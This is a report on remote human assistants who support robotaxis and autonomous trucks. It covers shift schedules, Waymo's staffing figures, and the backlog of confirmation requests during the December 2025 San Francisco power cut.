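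Companies differ widely in the hours they ask remote staff to work. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the trucking company Aurora uses 12-hour day and night shifts, three or four days in a row. Staff must leave their workstations during breaks and can report fatigue without penalty. At Tesla, remote assistants typically spend 7.5 hours in the seat, with two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch, and work no more than five days in a row.

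May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, and its assistants actively work 6 hours and 55 minutes per shift. Of these schedules, May's fits the laboratory evidence best, because breaks come before people have worked for several hours. Aurora's night shifts are more worrying, given the Swedish finding that driving at night made people much sleepier. Aurora replies that a truck can pull over safely if nobody answers. Pulling over makes slow responses less dangerous but doesn't protect against a tired person's bad advice.

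None of these companies has published error rates by hour of shift, and the experiments are too short to show what happens over months. A remote assistant who approves nearly every proposed manoeuvre may start to expect to approve the next one. The assistant could then be more likely to get an unusual question wrong, just as the luggage searchers missed more tools when tools were rare. Waymo retrains its assistants every six months and checks samples of their work, so it probably has data that could test this.

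### What Waymo has disclosed

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, supporting more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They work at four centres in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. A senior team based in the United States handles crashes and talks to the police.

In a letter to Markey, Waymo says that the average time between a car's request and the assistant's answer is "a matter of seconds". The car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. An assistant who has finished returns to a shared pool and may help a different car next. The queueing example has the same arrangement, which is efficient as long as requests don't coincide.

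Waymo treats the number of requests as confidential, and the six other companies also declined to say how often their staff help. The published figures do set an upper limit on the average staff time per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, which is 106 seconds for each of 400,000 weekly rides if the staff are never idle. The true figure must be lower, because the staff need some spare capacity and also deal with crashes and other problems.

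Waymo's cars therefore can't be driving under near-constant human guidance. But 106 seconds could cover several short requests per ride, so the limit doesn't show how often a car needs help. An average response time measured in seconds is also weak evidence about the longest waits, which matter most to an ambulance driver behind a stopped car.

Waymo measures its assistants on how accurately and quickly they answer. If managers put too much weight on speed, staff may hurry through the rare question that needs careful study. TÜV SÜD, an outside firm, audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed an industry guide to good practice. The audit of procedures is useful, but it doesn't show what share of answers are wrong. Waymo could publish that share without revealing how often its cars ask for help.

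### The San Francisco power cut

On the evening of 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes that night and the hearing that followed. Mobile phone networks also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which reports that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city.

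Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car would sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it could proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and the sudden rise in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers on already congested streets.

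The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes and crossed more than four dark signals for each one. If only one signal had been out, the same behaviour would probably have attracted little notice. The blackout led hundreds of cars to request help at the same time, and those that waited for a response made the traffic around them worse, which could have caused more cars to need help.

According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on its line for emergency services. Separate staff reserved for that line would keep it working when the cars' requests overwhelm the other staff.

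In January 2026, Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but it did not say how many cars had stalled (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). The number of long stops became public at the hearing in March.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The queue supports his view, since managers could have foreseen that a blackout would affect many cars at once. But the software also determined how often the cars requested confirmation, so the two causes are hard to separate.

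More assistants might not have cleared the streets quickly. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. If one car can't move until another does, and a different assistant is looking at each, neither assistant may see the solution, so someone needs to look at the whole group. *Introducing ROADS* describes a proposal to separate the people who drive individual vehicles from those who manage a fleet. The fleet managers could decide which car to release first.

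Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and will take robotaxis out of service if the assistants can't keep up. This is a sensible precaution because it reduces requests before cars start to block the road, although it also leaves people without rides during an emergency.

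Waymo has since begun updating its software to give cars information about whether a power cut affects a whole area. If this lets them cross dark signals with fewer confirmations, they will be able to run longer without human help in the conditions that caused the queue, but a person will also check fewer of those crossings. How much this reduces safety depends on how often an assistant's answer used to change what the car did, and Waymo keeps that figure confidential too.
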